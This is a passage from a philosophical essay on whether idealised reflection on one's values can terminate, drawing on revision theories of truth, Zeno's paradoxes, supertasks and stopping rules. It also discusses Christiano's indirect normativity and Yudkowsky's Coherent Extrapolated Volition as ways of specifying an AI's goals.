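At a limit stage, a sentence that has stopped changing keeps its value. For sentences that are still changing, Gupta and Belnap allow either value, whereas Herzberger counts a sentence as true at a limit only if it has been true at every stage from some point on. The table starts from the guess that no sentence is true and uses Herzberger's rule. It follows four sentences:

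- **Disjunction:** "Q is true or R is true", where Q is the sentence "The disjunction is true" and R is "The disjunction is not true."
- **Truth-teller:** "This sentence is true."
- **Liar:** "This sentence is not true."
- **Doubter:** "Some sentence on the list is not true", where the list begins with the doubter and each later sentence is "The previous sentence is true."

| Sentence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ω | ω + 1 | ω + 2 |
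|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | false | false | true | true | true | true | true |
| Truth-teller | false | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| Liar | false | true | false | true | false | true | false |
| Doubter | false | true | true | true | true | false | true |

The disjunction becomes true within two steps whatever the first guess. The truth-teller settles immediately on whatever value it started with, so its endpoint depends on an arbitrary choice. The liar changes at every step, and the limit rule only gives it a new starting point. Similarly, if the person who goes back and forth between a simple moral code and one with exceptions continued past ω, the limit rule would have to assign her a code, and then she would start alternating again.

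The doubter is true at every finite stage from stage 1 onwards, because some sentence further down the list isn't yet true. By stage ω, all the sentences on the list have become true, which makes the doubter false at ω + 1. It then becomes true again, but it becomes false at or just after every later limit. Someone who followed it through all the finite stages would see it change once and then stay true, but further reflection would still overturn it. A theory that defines a person's values by "unlimited" reflection therefore has to specify whether reflection continues past the finite stages. Gupta and Belnap define one theory of truth that requires sentences to stop changing and another that allows brief lapses like the doubter's, and they don't choose between them.

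In 1975, Saul Kripke found a way to keep the step monotone. His method lets sentences be neither true nor false, and a sentence that gains a truth value never loses it. The process must then reach a fixed point, where the liar has no truth value. But in most versions, the disjunction has none either, although ordinary reasoning shows that it is true. A person who never retracts anything is similarly sure to finish, but she may leave questions open that she could have settled by trying out an answer and revising it.

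### Deciding how to decide

Lipman (1991) uses infinite stages to study a regress in economics in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. In one example, someone can take $100 or an alternative that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She has all the information she needs, but hasn't worked out the answer. She could guess or calculate, and if she calculates, she has to choose a method. She may be as unsure which method is best as she was about which option to take, so she might first look for a way to choose among methods.

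Lipman represents this as a growing set of options. Level 0 contains only the two acts. Level 1 adds procedures for investigating her doubts about the acts before choosing one. Level 2 adds procedures for also investigating her doubts about the level-1 procedures, such as how long a calculation will take. Each higher level likewise adds procedures for investigating her doubts about those one level below.

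Pooling all the finite levels generally still leaves some procedures out. For example, someone reflecting on her values could investigate one doubt from level 0, then one from level 1, and so on through every finite level. This procedure draws on all of those levels, so it doesn't belong to any one of them. It becomes available only after ω, the first stage beyond all the finite ones, where it raises further doubts and leads to further procedures.

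Lipman proves that the set eventually stops growing. A single procedure can draw on only a limited, though possibly infinite, number of levels, and some ordinals are too long to reach from below in that many steps. At such an ordinal, every procedure already belongs to an earlier level, so the options include every way of resolving her doubts about those same options. Stage ω is enough if each calculation has finitely many possible results and covers finitely many kinds of doubt, and if the number of calculations a procedure can make is bounded.

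The proof assumes that adding an option doesn't change how the person sees the existing ones. It also limits how much information one calculation can use. If every conceivable calculation were available, there would always be more procedures than her recorded doubts could cover, and the set would have no fixed point.

Some economic models assume that people with limited rationality choose the best decision procedure. Lipman wanted to answer the objection that there is no reason to expect people who can't find the best act to find the best procedure. At his fixed point, the person chooses whichever option seems best to her, and her options already include every available way of thinking further. Her judgment may still be badly mistaken. The economist constructs the levels to describe her situation, and Lipman stresses that she doesn't climb them herself. The theorem doesn't show how to find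 the fixed point.

Lipman shows that a complete set of checks can exist, but even at the fixed point, no check can resolve every doubt about itself. Carlsmith's army of supervisors faced a similar difficulty, since any check on a person's reasoning could itself be mistaken. Lipman's result is also about someone who already has preferences and is unsure how to act on them, so it doesn't cover a person who might revise her preferences as she reflects.

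### A definition rather than a destination

A person who reflects one step at a time is always at a finite stage, so she can't reach ω however long she lives. A subjectivist could still define her values as those she would hold at the first stage where further reflection changes nothing, even if that stage lies beyond ω. Trammell's second theorem likewise defines an act's value by continuing through the transfinite levels of uncertainty, and the value exists even if nobody works through them all.

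Such a definition requires a limit rule, and the choice of rule can affect the result. Pooling the judgments from every stage is natural for someone who only adds judgments, but it would leave a person who changes her mind with contradictory ones. If the theorist chooses a rule for her, it may settle questions that her own attitudes left open. If she chooses the rule herself, she must again choose the procedure that is supposed to determine what she values. The person at stage ω would also be very unlike her. If she kept a separate memory of every step, she would have infinitely many memories, which no human mind could hold.

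People can sometimes work out what happens at an infinite stage without going through the earlier ones. The woman who considers one generation at a time could notice that each generation leads her to accept the next, and conclude by a short proof that she would accept them all. But we can't expect a general method. If Iris could look back from ω, she would know whether her verdict had settled. No program can determine this in every case, even if it can revise its answers by trial and error. Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal be limit-computable would therefore exclude some endpoints just beyond ω.

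Ordinals can also show that reflection ends after finitely many steps, even when nobody can say in advance how many. Suppose a man has two open questions of principle and three about particular cases. Settling a case never raises new questions, but settling a principle may raise any finite number of questions about cases. The number of open questions can therefore rise, so it doesn't measure progress.

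He can instead describe his position by an ordinal, ω × 2 + 3, in which each principle counts for ω and each case for 1. If he settles a case, he moves down to ω × 2 + 2. If he then settles a principle and this raises a thousand new cases, he moves to ω + 1,002, which is still lower. His reflection must eventually end, because any step down from ω leads to a finite number, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. If a case could raise a new question of principle, the ordinal could go up, and this proof would no longer apply.

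## Comparison with Zeno's paradoxes and other infinite regresses

A person who reflects one step at a time never reaches stage ω. In the fifth century BC, Zeno of Elea argued that a runner never reaches the end of a track either, because he would first have to complete infinitely many shorter runs. Runners do finish, so Zeno's argument has a flaw, and arguments that reflection can't end might have the same one.

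### Achilles and the two forms of the Dichotomy

Zeno was defending Parmenides, who taught that all change is an illusion. Zeno's arguments about motion survive mainly because Aristotle tried to refute them. In the most famous one, Achilles chases a tortoise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes*, Achilles runs 1 metre per second, while the tortoise crawls a tenth as fast and starts 0.9 metres ahead. By the time Achilles has run 0.9 metres, the tortoise is 0.09 metres further on. When he has run those 0.09 metres, it is 0.009 metres further on. Each time he reaches the tortoise's last position, it has moved again, so Zeno concludes that he never catches it.

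In the progressive form of Zeno's Dichotomy, Achilles runs half of a track, then half of what remains, and so on. These runs cover 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … of the track, and there is no last one. In the regressive form, he must run a quarter of the track before he can run half, an eighth before he can run a quarter, and so on. The stretches, in the order he must run them, are …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2. There is no first one, so he seems unable even to start.

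### Adding up the stretches

Aristotle answered that time divides in the same way as distance. Achilles has half the time for half the track, a quarter of the time for the next quarter, and so on. But Aristotle realised that the time then also has infinitely many parts, which raises the question of how they can all pass. His fuller answer was that an ordinary run is continuous. It could be divided at infinitely many points, but the runner divides it at a point only by doing something there, such as stopping. Aristotle thought that nobody could complete infinitely many separate runs, and that ordinary runners don't have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that infinitely many separate runs are impossible, since a runner who paused for shorter and shorter times could apparently still finish.

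The modern answer relies on Augustin-Louis Cauchy's nineteenth-century definition of the sum of an infinite series as the number that its running totals approach, if there is one. After n catch-ups, Achilles has run 1 − 1/10ⁿ metres in 1 − 1/10ⁿ seconds. Both totals approach 1, so he catches the tortoise after one second, one metre from where he started.

Without a definition of an infinite sum, intuition leads to contradictions. The series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to add up to 0 if we pair each 1 with the −1 after it, but to 1 if we set the first term aside and pair up the rest. Under Cauchy's definition, the series has no sum because its running totals alternate between 1 and 0.

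The sum shows that infinitely many stretches fit into one second, but not how anyone could complete a series that has no last member. Max Black argued that nobody could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016), his critics replied that "complete" can mean either performing a final action or leaving no action undone. The two always go together in finite tasks, but Achilles runs every stretch even though there is no last one.

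The sum also doesn't depend on the order of the stretches, so it is the same in the regressive Dichotomy, where there is no first stretch. This doesn't matter for Achilles, because the stretches are only parts of one continuous run, and his speed in each doesn't come from the one before.

### Approaching a value and waiting for approval

Trammell's example of an act worth 1/3 has the progressive form. The cautious theory's claims are the running totals of the series

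1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …

The partial sums of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... approach 1/3 much as Achilles approaches the meeting point. If S is the sum of the series, multiplying every term by 4 gives 4S = 1 + S, so S = 1/3.

This shortcut works only if the series has a sum. For 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, similar reasoning gives S = 1 − S, so S = 1/2, even though the running totals alternate between 1 and 0. Trammell's theorem rules out this problem by guaranteeing that a limit exists.

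The regress of checking in *On the limits of idealized values* has the same form as the regressive Dichotomy, because each check has to wait for a further one. The approvals would have to arrive in the order …, third check, second check, first check, original step, so there is no first approval.

Making the checks faster wouldn't help. Suppose the first check takes place between 12:30 and 1:00, the check on it between 12:15 and 12:30, the check on that one between 12:07:30 and 12:15, and so on back towards noon. Together they take exactly one hour, and each check comes after the one that is supposed to approve it. Even if none of them finds a mistake, we still can't tell at one o'clock whether the original step has been approved. We know only that each check counts if and only if the check before it counts, which is true if they all count, but also if none of them does. We can't work out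 which is the case from the fact that the times add up to an hour.

### Benign and vicious regresses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member in some sense generates the next. Many such regresses are harmless, and philosophers call these benign. For example, if snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and it is true that this is true, and so on. Each truth depends on the one before it, and the first depends only on the color of snow.

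A regress is usually vicious if each member depends on the next for something that none of them has on its own. Suppose a man promises to lend his friend $10 once he has borrowed it from his sister, who has to borrow it from a neighbour, who has to borrow it from a colleague, and so on. The friend will never get the $10, however many people join the chain, because they can all pass money on but none of them has any. Similarly, each check on a set of values can pass on approval but has none of its own.

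Which members of a regress depend on which matters, not the order in which we list them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Infinite Regress Arguments*, the direction in which we see a regress going has no importance in itself. In the case of uncertainty about norms, for example, Tarsney and Trammell describe the same levels differently. In the argument that Tarsney examines, Martha can't act on any norm until a higher one permits it, so she never acts. At every level, Trammell's agent learns a range that contains the act's final value. She can use that range immediately, without a higher level to confirm it, because she is already certain of the Dominance Principle.

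Some philosophers deny that every chain of dependence must reach a foundation. Orilia discusses the view that some never do, and reports that Ross Cameron examined several arguments against such chains and found them inadequate. O'Conaill and Pearson (2023), in *Infinite Regresses, Ground Conditions & Metaphysical Satisfaction*, concede that a strong version of the regress argument for foundations is open to objection, and prefer a modest one. But the problem with the checks doesn't rely on a general principle about foundations. Even if an endless chain of approvals is possible, so is an endless chain with no approvals, and a subjectivist needs something to determine which one she has.

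### Carroll's tortoise

In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Lewis Carroll gave Zeno's characters a second regress. Achilles has caught the tortoise and wants it to accept a short proof:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

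The tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't see why it must accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, then Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, but wants to know why it must accept Z now that it accepts A, B and C. Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, then Z must be true, and the tortoise asks the same question. Achilles can go on adding premises forever without bringing the tortoise any closer to accepting Z.

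The usual diagnosis is that Achilles should never have written down C as a premise. People follow a rule of inference by drawing the conclusion from the premises. They don't have to accept the rule as another premise first. If they did, they would need a further rule for using that premise.

The same is true of the standards a person uses in reflection. She can write down her standards and examine them, but she needs some method for examining them. If she had to approve that method before using it, she could never start, and neither could anyone checking her. So no reasoning, about values or geometry, can meet the demand that a person approve every step before relying on it.

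We can't tell from Carroll's story which unapproved steps to trust. Hardly anyone doubts that Z follows from A and B, but people disagree about how much weight to give simple principles relative to intuitions about cases. A person has to start with some way of weighing them, and a subjectivist still has to explain why that way rather than another should determine what is valuable for that person.

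### Steps that don't get shorter

Achilles can complete the infinitely many steps needed to catch the tortoise because each takes a tenth as long as the one before. The steps of reflection don't seem to get shorter in this way. If a person needs an hour for each level of uncertainty in Trammell's example, they will never finish infinitely many levels, even though the gap between the two theories shrinks to a quarter of its size each time.

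| Steps taken | Distance Achilles has left | Time he has used | Gap between the theories | Time she has used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.9 s | 1/4 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 0.01 m | 0.99 s | 1/16 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 0.001 m | 0.999 s | 1/64 | 3 hours |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ m | 0.9999999999 s | about one millionth | 10 hours |
| All of them | 0 | 1 s | 0 | no finite time |

Both series converge, but only Achilles' steps fit into a finite time. Someone who spends an hour on each step of reflection can still get very close to the limit in a day if her reflection converges quickly. If it converged more slowly, with an error of 1/n after n steps, she would need a million hours, or about 114 years, to get within one millionth of the limit.

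Each step of reflection may even take longer than the last. If each level of checks takes ten times as much work as the one before, a person would have to work more than ten times as fast at each new level to finish all the levels in a finite time. Some steps can't be hurried at all, such as living with a family of herders for a season.

A faster thinker would need less time per step, but infinitely many steps would still take forever unless her speed increased without limit. She can avoid going through them all only by working out the limit another way, as with the act worth 1/3. A subjectivist can still define a person's values as those she would have after all the steps, but only if there is a particular state she would then be in.

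### Thomson's lamp

James Thomson coined the term *supertask* in 1954 for a task that consists of infinitely many steps but takes a finite time. He argued that supertasks are impossible because they lead to contradictions, and his best-known example is a lamp with a single button. The lamp is off at first. Someone presses the button after one minute, again after another half minute, then after a quarter of a minute, and so on, so that all the presses are finished after two minutes. Thomson argued that the lamp must then be either on or off, but that it can't be either. It can't be on, because each time she switched it on, she switched it off again, and it can't be off, because each time she switched it off, she switched it on again.

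Benacerraf (1962), in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics*, found a gap in this argument. He imagined two people, Aladdin and Bernard, who follow Thomson's instructions exactly. After two minutes, Aladdin's lamp is on and Bernard's is off. Neither outcome contradicts the instructions, because they cover every moment before the two-minute mark but not the mark itself. Gwiazda, in *Two concepts of completing an infinite number of tasks*, reports that most people consider this reply successful. In *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, John Norton takes the similar view that when any supertask leads to a contradiction, it always seems possible to trace the contradiction to an added assumption.

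Two people who keep moving between a simple moral code and one with exceptions could agree at every finite step and still differ at stage ω, as Aladdin's and Bernard's lamps do. So even if we assume that someone somehow completes this sequence of verdicts, the sequence doesn't determine which code the phrase "what she would value after unlimited reflection" refers to.

Achilles' position after infinitely many catch-ups doesn't follow from the series alone either. Benacerraf describes a genie who shrinks as he runs, with his height always proportional to the distance left, and who vanishes at the finish. He occupies every point before the finish but not the finish itself. To conclude that Achilles reaches the tortoise, we have to assume that he moves continuously and doesn't disappear. In Trammell's example, the additional assumption is the Dominance Principle, which rules out every value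 except 1/3. But the person with two codes has accepted no principle for choosing between them.

She might take the average of her views. If 1 stands for "on" and 0 for "off", the average of the lamp's states approaches 1/2. Thomson considered the value 1/2 but saw no sense in calling a lamp half on. An average may make more sense for some questions of value, such as how much to give to charity, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to break a promise. The average also depends on how long she holds each view. If she held the simple code for one step, the other for two, the simple code again for four, and so on, doubling the period each time, the average would never settle and would keep moving between about one third and two thirds.

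More details about the process can sometimes settle the matter. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton imagined a metal ball bouncing on a plate, each bounce lasting half as long as the one before. When the ball comes to rest, the lamp will be on if contact with the plate switches it on, and off if contact switches it off. The ball's height converges even though the lamp's state doesn't. A person's moral verdicts could likewise depend on something that converges. Suppose her preference for the simple code has a strength of 1/2, then −1/4, then 1/8, then −1/16, where a negative number means that she prefers the code with exceptions. She changes her verdict at every step, but in the limit she is evenly torn between the codes, so her verdict there depends on how she deals with ties.

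### Progress that doesn't last

A person's situation after infinitely many steps can also be the opposite of what her progress suggested. In an example from John Littlewood, someone first puts balls 1 to 10 in a jar and takes out ball 1. At the second step, she puts in balls 11 to 20 and takes out ball 2, and so on. After a hundred steps, the jar contains 900 balls. But if she could complete every step, the jar would be empty, assuming removed balls stay out, because she removes each ball at the step with the same number.

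The balls could instead be a woman's doubts. At each step she settles her oldest doubt, but the step also raises ten new ones. She eventually settles every doubt she ever has, so if none of them returns, she has none left at stage ω, even though she has more open questions after each finite step and an observer would say she was making no progress.

By contrast, a puzzle by Jeffrey Barrett and Frank Arntzenius shows how choosing the larger gain at every step can lead to a worse result after infinitely many steps. A player receives an endless series of offers. Each time, she can take $1, or she can take a larger number of new, numbered dollar bills and return the lowest-numbered bill she holds. The second option leaves her $3 better off at the first offer, $7 at the second, and more each time after that. But if she always chooses it and completes the series, she returns every bill at some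 point and ends up with nothing, which is far worse than if she had always taken $1.

Reflection could have the same flaw. Each revision might give a person several new convictions that she values highly but remove her oldest one. She would approve of every step, yet have no convictions left at stage ω. If she had only finitely many possible states, such a series of improvements would have to end in a state better than all the earlier ones. If she had infinitely many, we couldn't conclude anything about the limit even from a score that rises at every step, unless we made a further assumption, such as that the score changes continuously.

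### Proofs about limits

Zeno's distances follow such a simple rule that a few lines of algebra prove where Achilles ends up. The halting problem rules out a general method for finding such proofs. Suppose Achilles is on a 100-metre track and runs half of the remaining distance each time a Turing machine M makes a move, stopping for good if M halts. After 17 runs, he has less than a millimetre left, so the spectators know almost exactly where he will end up. But he reaches the finishing line only if M never halts, and no general method can determine whether it does.

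If Achilles runs at a constant speed, it seems the spectators can simply wait until he has had time to run 100 metres, then check whether he is on the line. This works only if M keeps up with him, which requires M to make infinitely many moves in a finite time.

### Machines that speed up

Hermann Weyl suggested in 1949 that if Achilles can complete Zeno's run, a machine should also be able to complete infinitely many tasks in a finite time. An *accelerating machine*, or Zeno machine, would make its first move in one minute, its second in half a minute, its third in a quarter of a minute, and so on. It would finish all its moves in two minutes.

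Such a machine could solve the halting problem for ordinary machines. It would simulate M and raise a flag if and only if M halted. Anyone who looked at the flag after two minutes would know whether M ever halts. Because Nora gives up her principle only if M halts, they would also know whether she will keep it forever.

Iris's case is more difficult because she may change her verdict infinitely often. If the machine moved its flag every time she did, the flag's final position might be undetermined, like the final state of Thomson's lamp. Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis avoided this problem in 2000 by giving their infinite-time machines a limit rule, under which a symbol on the tape that keeps changing between 0 and 1 counts as 1 at the limit. The machine could then write a 1 each time Iris changed her verdict and immediately change it back to 0. After two minutes, the symbol would be 1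 if she never stopped changing her mind, and 0 if she did. We could therefore use the machine to find out whether her verdict ever settles, but only because the limit rule stipulates a value for symbols that keep changing.

Accelerating machines also have their own halting problem, for the same reason as ordinary ones. Suppose an accelerating machine Z could always settle on the right answer to whether a given accelerating machine, run on its own program, leaves its flag up from some move onwards. We could then build an accelerating machine that runs Z and does the opposite of what Z predicts, so Z would be wrong about that machine.

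A more powerful machine could use accelerating machines as parts and answer every question about them, but the same argument would then apply to the more powerful machines. An ideal adviser with an accelerating mind could therefore settle every question about people like Nora, but not every question about advisers like herself.

Nobody knows how to build an accelerating machine, and one with moving parts would need unlimited speed. General relativity might allow an alternative in which nobody has to speed up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* describes possible universes in which Bob travels forever, while Alice takes only a finite time to reach a place where she can receive a signal from any point on his path. Bob could reflect at an ordinary pace and send a signal if he ever gave up some moral principle. If Alice arrived and found no signal, she would know that he never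 gives it up.

In the simplest universe of this kind, Bob would need infinite fuel, and even the slightest noise in his signals would eventually become too strong for Alice to understand them. Physicists and philosophers have found other such universes without these problems, but they involve time travel or holes in spacetime, and it is still an open question whether any of them is physically reasonable. Bob would also have to live forever, and Alice could learn his final verdict only if he had one. If he kept changing his mind forever and signaled each change, she could not infer his final values from the signals, just as we cannot infer from Thomson's instructions whether the lamp ends up on or off.

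## Ending reflection by a stopping rule

Nobody has a mind that speeds up without limit, so anyone who wants to act on her values has to stop reflecting after finitely many steps, whether or not she has reached a fixed point. Under a *stopping rule*, she stops for some other reason, such as having used up the time she set aside or having decided that another hour of thought isn't worth the trouble. She can use such a rule to decide when to act, but it is harder to explain why the view she holds at that moment should have any special authority.

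### A fixed budget

*Indirect decision theory*, an essay on describing one's preferences to a powerful AI system, defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it "after an idealized process of reflection". This definition is incomplete until someone specifies the process, which Christiano (2012) tried to do in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The term "indirect normativity", which he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means describing a way of finding out what is valuable instead of listing valuable things.

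Christiano's procedure starts with a record of how a real person responds to what she sees and hears. The simplest model that matches the record serves as a simulated version of her. The procedure places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with powerful computers and a very long time to think about what is good, and defines her values as whatever she reports at the end. This definition has a definite meaning even if nobody runs the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to defining a number as "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state and very hard to compute. An AI system whose goal is defined this way would have to estimate what the simulated person would conclude.

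The procedure avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring values from behaviour. It uses the model only to predict what the person would say, so nobody has to separate her values from her biases.

A fixed limit on the number of steps also guarantees an output. If the environment allows exactly N steps, the program then reads whatever the person has written, or zero if she has written nothing. This program always halts, so the halting problem doesn't arise. But the person may not have reached a fixed point by step N. If Francene starts with a plan to visit Los Angeles and never learns from her earlier rounds, her plan after a billion steps is San Francisco, and one step later it is New York. If Nora still accepts her principle at step N, the machine she simulates might halt at step N + 1.

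The choice of N doesn't matter if the person's reflection ends before step N, and it matters little if she is converging quickly. The donor who halves her distance from 60 percent at each step is within 0.00002 percentage points of it after 20 steps. The procedure is therefore reasonable for someone who expects her reflection to have settled well enough by the deadline. She could test this by working out what she would conclude with twice the time. Reaching the same verdict would be encouraging, but a verdict can stay the same through many doublings and then change, as it did with the stubborn theories.

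The simulated person also knows that she has a deadline, so her report is more than a snapshot of her views when time runs out. She can notice that she is going in circles, spend her last century settling what she can, and write down a compromise on the rest. This makes the result depend less on the exact value of N, but she then needs a stopping rule of her own.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal replaces the question of what is right with the question "how long do we run the simulation?", about which people have no reliable intuitions. The essay makes a similar complaint about choosing what to include in the model of the person. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity for hunger may be part of what makes people care about suffering. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include it, and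 that choice could affect centuries of later thought. The essay grants that the person's moral philosophy might stabilise in the long run, but this too may depend on details, such as whether the environment regularly subjects her to stressful events.

These objections are serious for a subjectivist, who would have to explain why one budget and one model make things valuable and slightly different ones don't. They matter less for Christiano's purpose. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, and he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

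### Acting only where the answers agree

Another approach lets reflection settle some questions and leaves the others open. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this as the initial goal of a superintelligent AI. He defines a person's *volition* as what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more like the person she wishes she were. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B.

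Few questions are as easy as Fred's, and Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise in predicting a volition. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone might not want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find her own volition incomprehensible.

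In the model, path dependence produces spread. If the order in which someone reads two novels would determine her view of egoism, and nothing has yet fixed that order, her volition on egoism has a large spread.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act for humankind as a whole, and only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of people might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 percent. The AI also needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. For example, if there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. But he thinks it probably is a good reason to stop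 anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle are too high, an early version of the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

In a later statement quoted in LessWrong's entry on the proposal, Yudkowsky says the word "coherent" describes a filter, not a prediction that people's values will agree. The filter lets the AI act only on the parts of a volition that cohere. Where reflection could end in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open for each and not choose between them. One of the main problems the entry itself lists is that human values may not converge. If coherence is a filter, a lack of convergence wouldn't make the proposal false, but it could leave the AI with very little to do.

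Choosing how much agreement to require is hard even when only one person is reflecting. Suppose Giovanni, with his three conflicting beliefs about the drowning child and the suit, could reflect in many ways, and that a different third of his possible future selves would give up each belief while keeping the other two. Two thirds of these selves then keep each belief. If 60 percent agreement is enough, all three beliefs pass the filter, although they can't all be true and none of the selves accepts all of them.

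A stricter filter avoids this contradiction. If n claims are jointly inconsistent, every consistent self rejects at least one of them, so their average support is at most (n − 1)/n. They can't all pass a filter that requires more than that. The filter must require more than two thirds support for three claims and more than 99 percent for a hundred. Only unanimity rules out contradictions among any number of claims, but it would let a single eccentric self veto almost anything.

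The filter also applies to selves who have reflected for some finite time, and they may agree now but disagree later, or share a mistake, as in false convergence. Yudkowsky doesn't assume that the initial method of extrapolation is right. He wants it to determine what method people would prefer and, if necessary, replace itself with that one. He acknowledges that different starting methods may lead to different self-approving ones, although they might also lead to the same one.

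Within days of drafting the essay, Yudkowsky no longer thought that his rules about how much agreement is needed should automatically be part of the starting method. He worried that if the starting method required broad compromise, people would have to compromise even on whether to abandon compromise, and might never be able to abandon it. So a rule for stopping safely can also be very hard to replace.

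### When another round isn't worth it

People usually stop thinking about a decision when more thought would take too much time or effort. The philosopher Hanti Lin argued in 2014 that this can also end the regress of deciding how to decide. Thinking further is one more option alongside the acts a person is choosing between. According to Trammell's summary, the person may justifiably stop once thinking further is no longer obviously better than doing one of those acts.

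Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her savings to a hospice or a malaria charity, and currently favours the hospice. If she is wrong, correcting the mistake would be worth 50 hours of her time to her. Each round of reflection takes one hour. She thinks the first round has a 20 percent chance of changing her verdict, and that this chance halves with each later round.

| Round | Chance that it changes the verdict | Expected gain | Cost | Net gain |
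|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 hours | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| 2 | 10% | 5 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1.25 hours | 1 hour | 0.25 hours |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.625 hours | 1 hour | −0.375 hours |

By this calculation, she should stop after four rounds, even though she hasn't reached a fixed point. The chance that any later round would change her verdict is at most 2.5 percent, which is the sum of the chances for each later round.

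Looking only one round ahead can make her stop too early. Suppose an argument takes ten hours to work through, is useless until she finishes it, and then has a 50 percent chance of changing her verdict. The first hour alone seems to be a waste, but working through the whole argument takes 10 hours and has an expected gain of 25 hours.

The calculation also relies on numbers she had to estimate. Suppose that before round 4 she isn't sure of the 2.5 percent, and thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 4 percent. The round would lose half an hour on average if the chance is 1 percent and gain an hour if it is 4 percent. If she goes ahead without checking, her expected gain is still 0.25 hours. If she could find out the true chance first, she would go ahead only if it was 4 percent, and her expected gain would be 0.5 hours. She should therefore spend at most 15 minutes finding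 out. But that limit depends on her belief that the two chances are equally likely, which she could also investigate.

This regress is less threatening than the regress of checking, because the stakes have fallen from 50 hours to 15 minutes. If they keep falling by at least a fixed proportion at each level, and every thought takes at least some minimum time, then from some level on no further thought can be worth the time it takes. This holds even if there is no last level, but she does need to know that the stakes keep falling.

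The choice of rule can restart the regress in another way. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, points out that gathering information is a gamble, since a person can't know beforehand what she will learn. Whether to gather it depends on which risks she should take, so the reasoning threatens to become circular if that is what she wants to find out. The woman used expected gains, but a more cautious rule might require her to keep thinking as long as there is any chance of a serious mistake. She would then have to choose between the rules, and decide how long to spend choosing.

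Harris calls his proposed solution "when forced, do your best". A person must either act now or go on deliberating, and deliberating is itself a choice, so she can't suspend all her decisions until she has found an approved rule. Lin's condition is similarly undemanding, because it doesn't require her to calculate whether another round is worthwhile. If she can't tell whether the chance is 1 percent or 4 percent, the next round isn't obviously better than acting, and she may stop.

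Both solutions explain how someone can stop without being irrational, but they are less useful to a subjectivist who wants to know what is valuable. A woman with a free afternoon would take all four rounds, while one whose time was three times as precious would stop after two. It would be strange if this difference made different things valuable for them. The rule also requires a single scale for measuring gains, which a person may not have when reflection changes what she values. For example, an altruist who considers reading the novel that would turn him into an egoist expects a loss by his present values and a gain by his later ones.

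### Deciding who to be

In the second half of *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith gives up the search for a procedure whose output a person would have to accept. He thinks many subjectivists have kept a habit that makes sense only for realists. They treat every choice as an attempt to match an existing standard, though for them the standard is an improved version of themselves.

Carlsmith illustrates the trouble with a simple theory, on which something is good if a person would believe it to be good given full information. Suppose she now has full information and wonders whether pleasure is good. According to the theory, the answer depends on whether she believes it is, which is what she was trying to decide. Any belief she forms will be true, but the theory can't help her form one. Carlsmith notes that theories based on desires may avoid this circularity, because people don't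 normally have to decide what to desire. He still thinks that subjectivists need a kind of choice that creates a standard instead of trying to conform to one.

A person makes such choices throughout reflection, whenever she decides which books, experiences or advisers to trust, and not only once all the information is in. Carlsmith thinks she could reject her idealised self even if every procedure led to the same one. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend would only have learned a fact about himself, and would still have to choose how to respond.

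Carlsmith still uses imaginary advisers on these terms. One is a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it a good deal, partly because it remains recognisably like him. He then imagines the ghost making copies, modifying itself and founding a civilisation. As the ghosts become harder to understand, he becomes less confident in their values, much as Yudkowsky wanted a volition to have less influence the more distant it was.

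This lets a person stop at any step, since she no longer needs the procedure to show that her choice is right. But if choosing makes the choice right, it is hard to see what the careless woman who dropped Custom to save herself work did wrong. Carlsmith calls such choices "infallible" in a sense, and admits he has no worked-out account of how they can avoid being arbitrary. He expects them to differ from a choice between two identical bales of hay, because the person isn't indifferent between the options.

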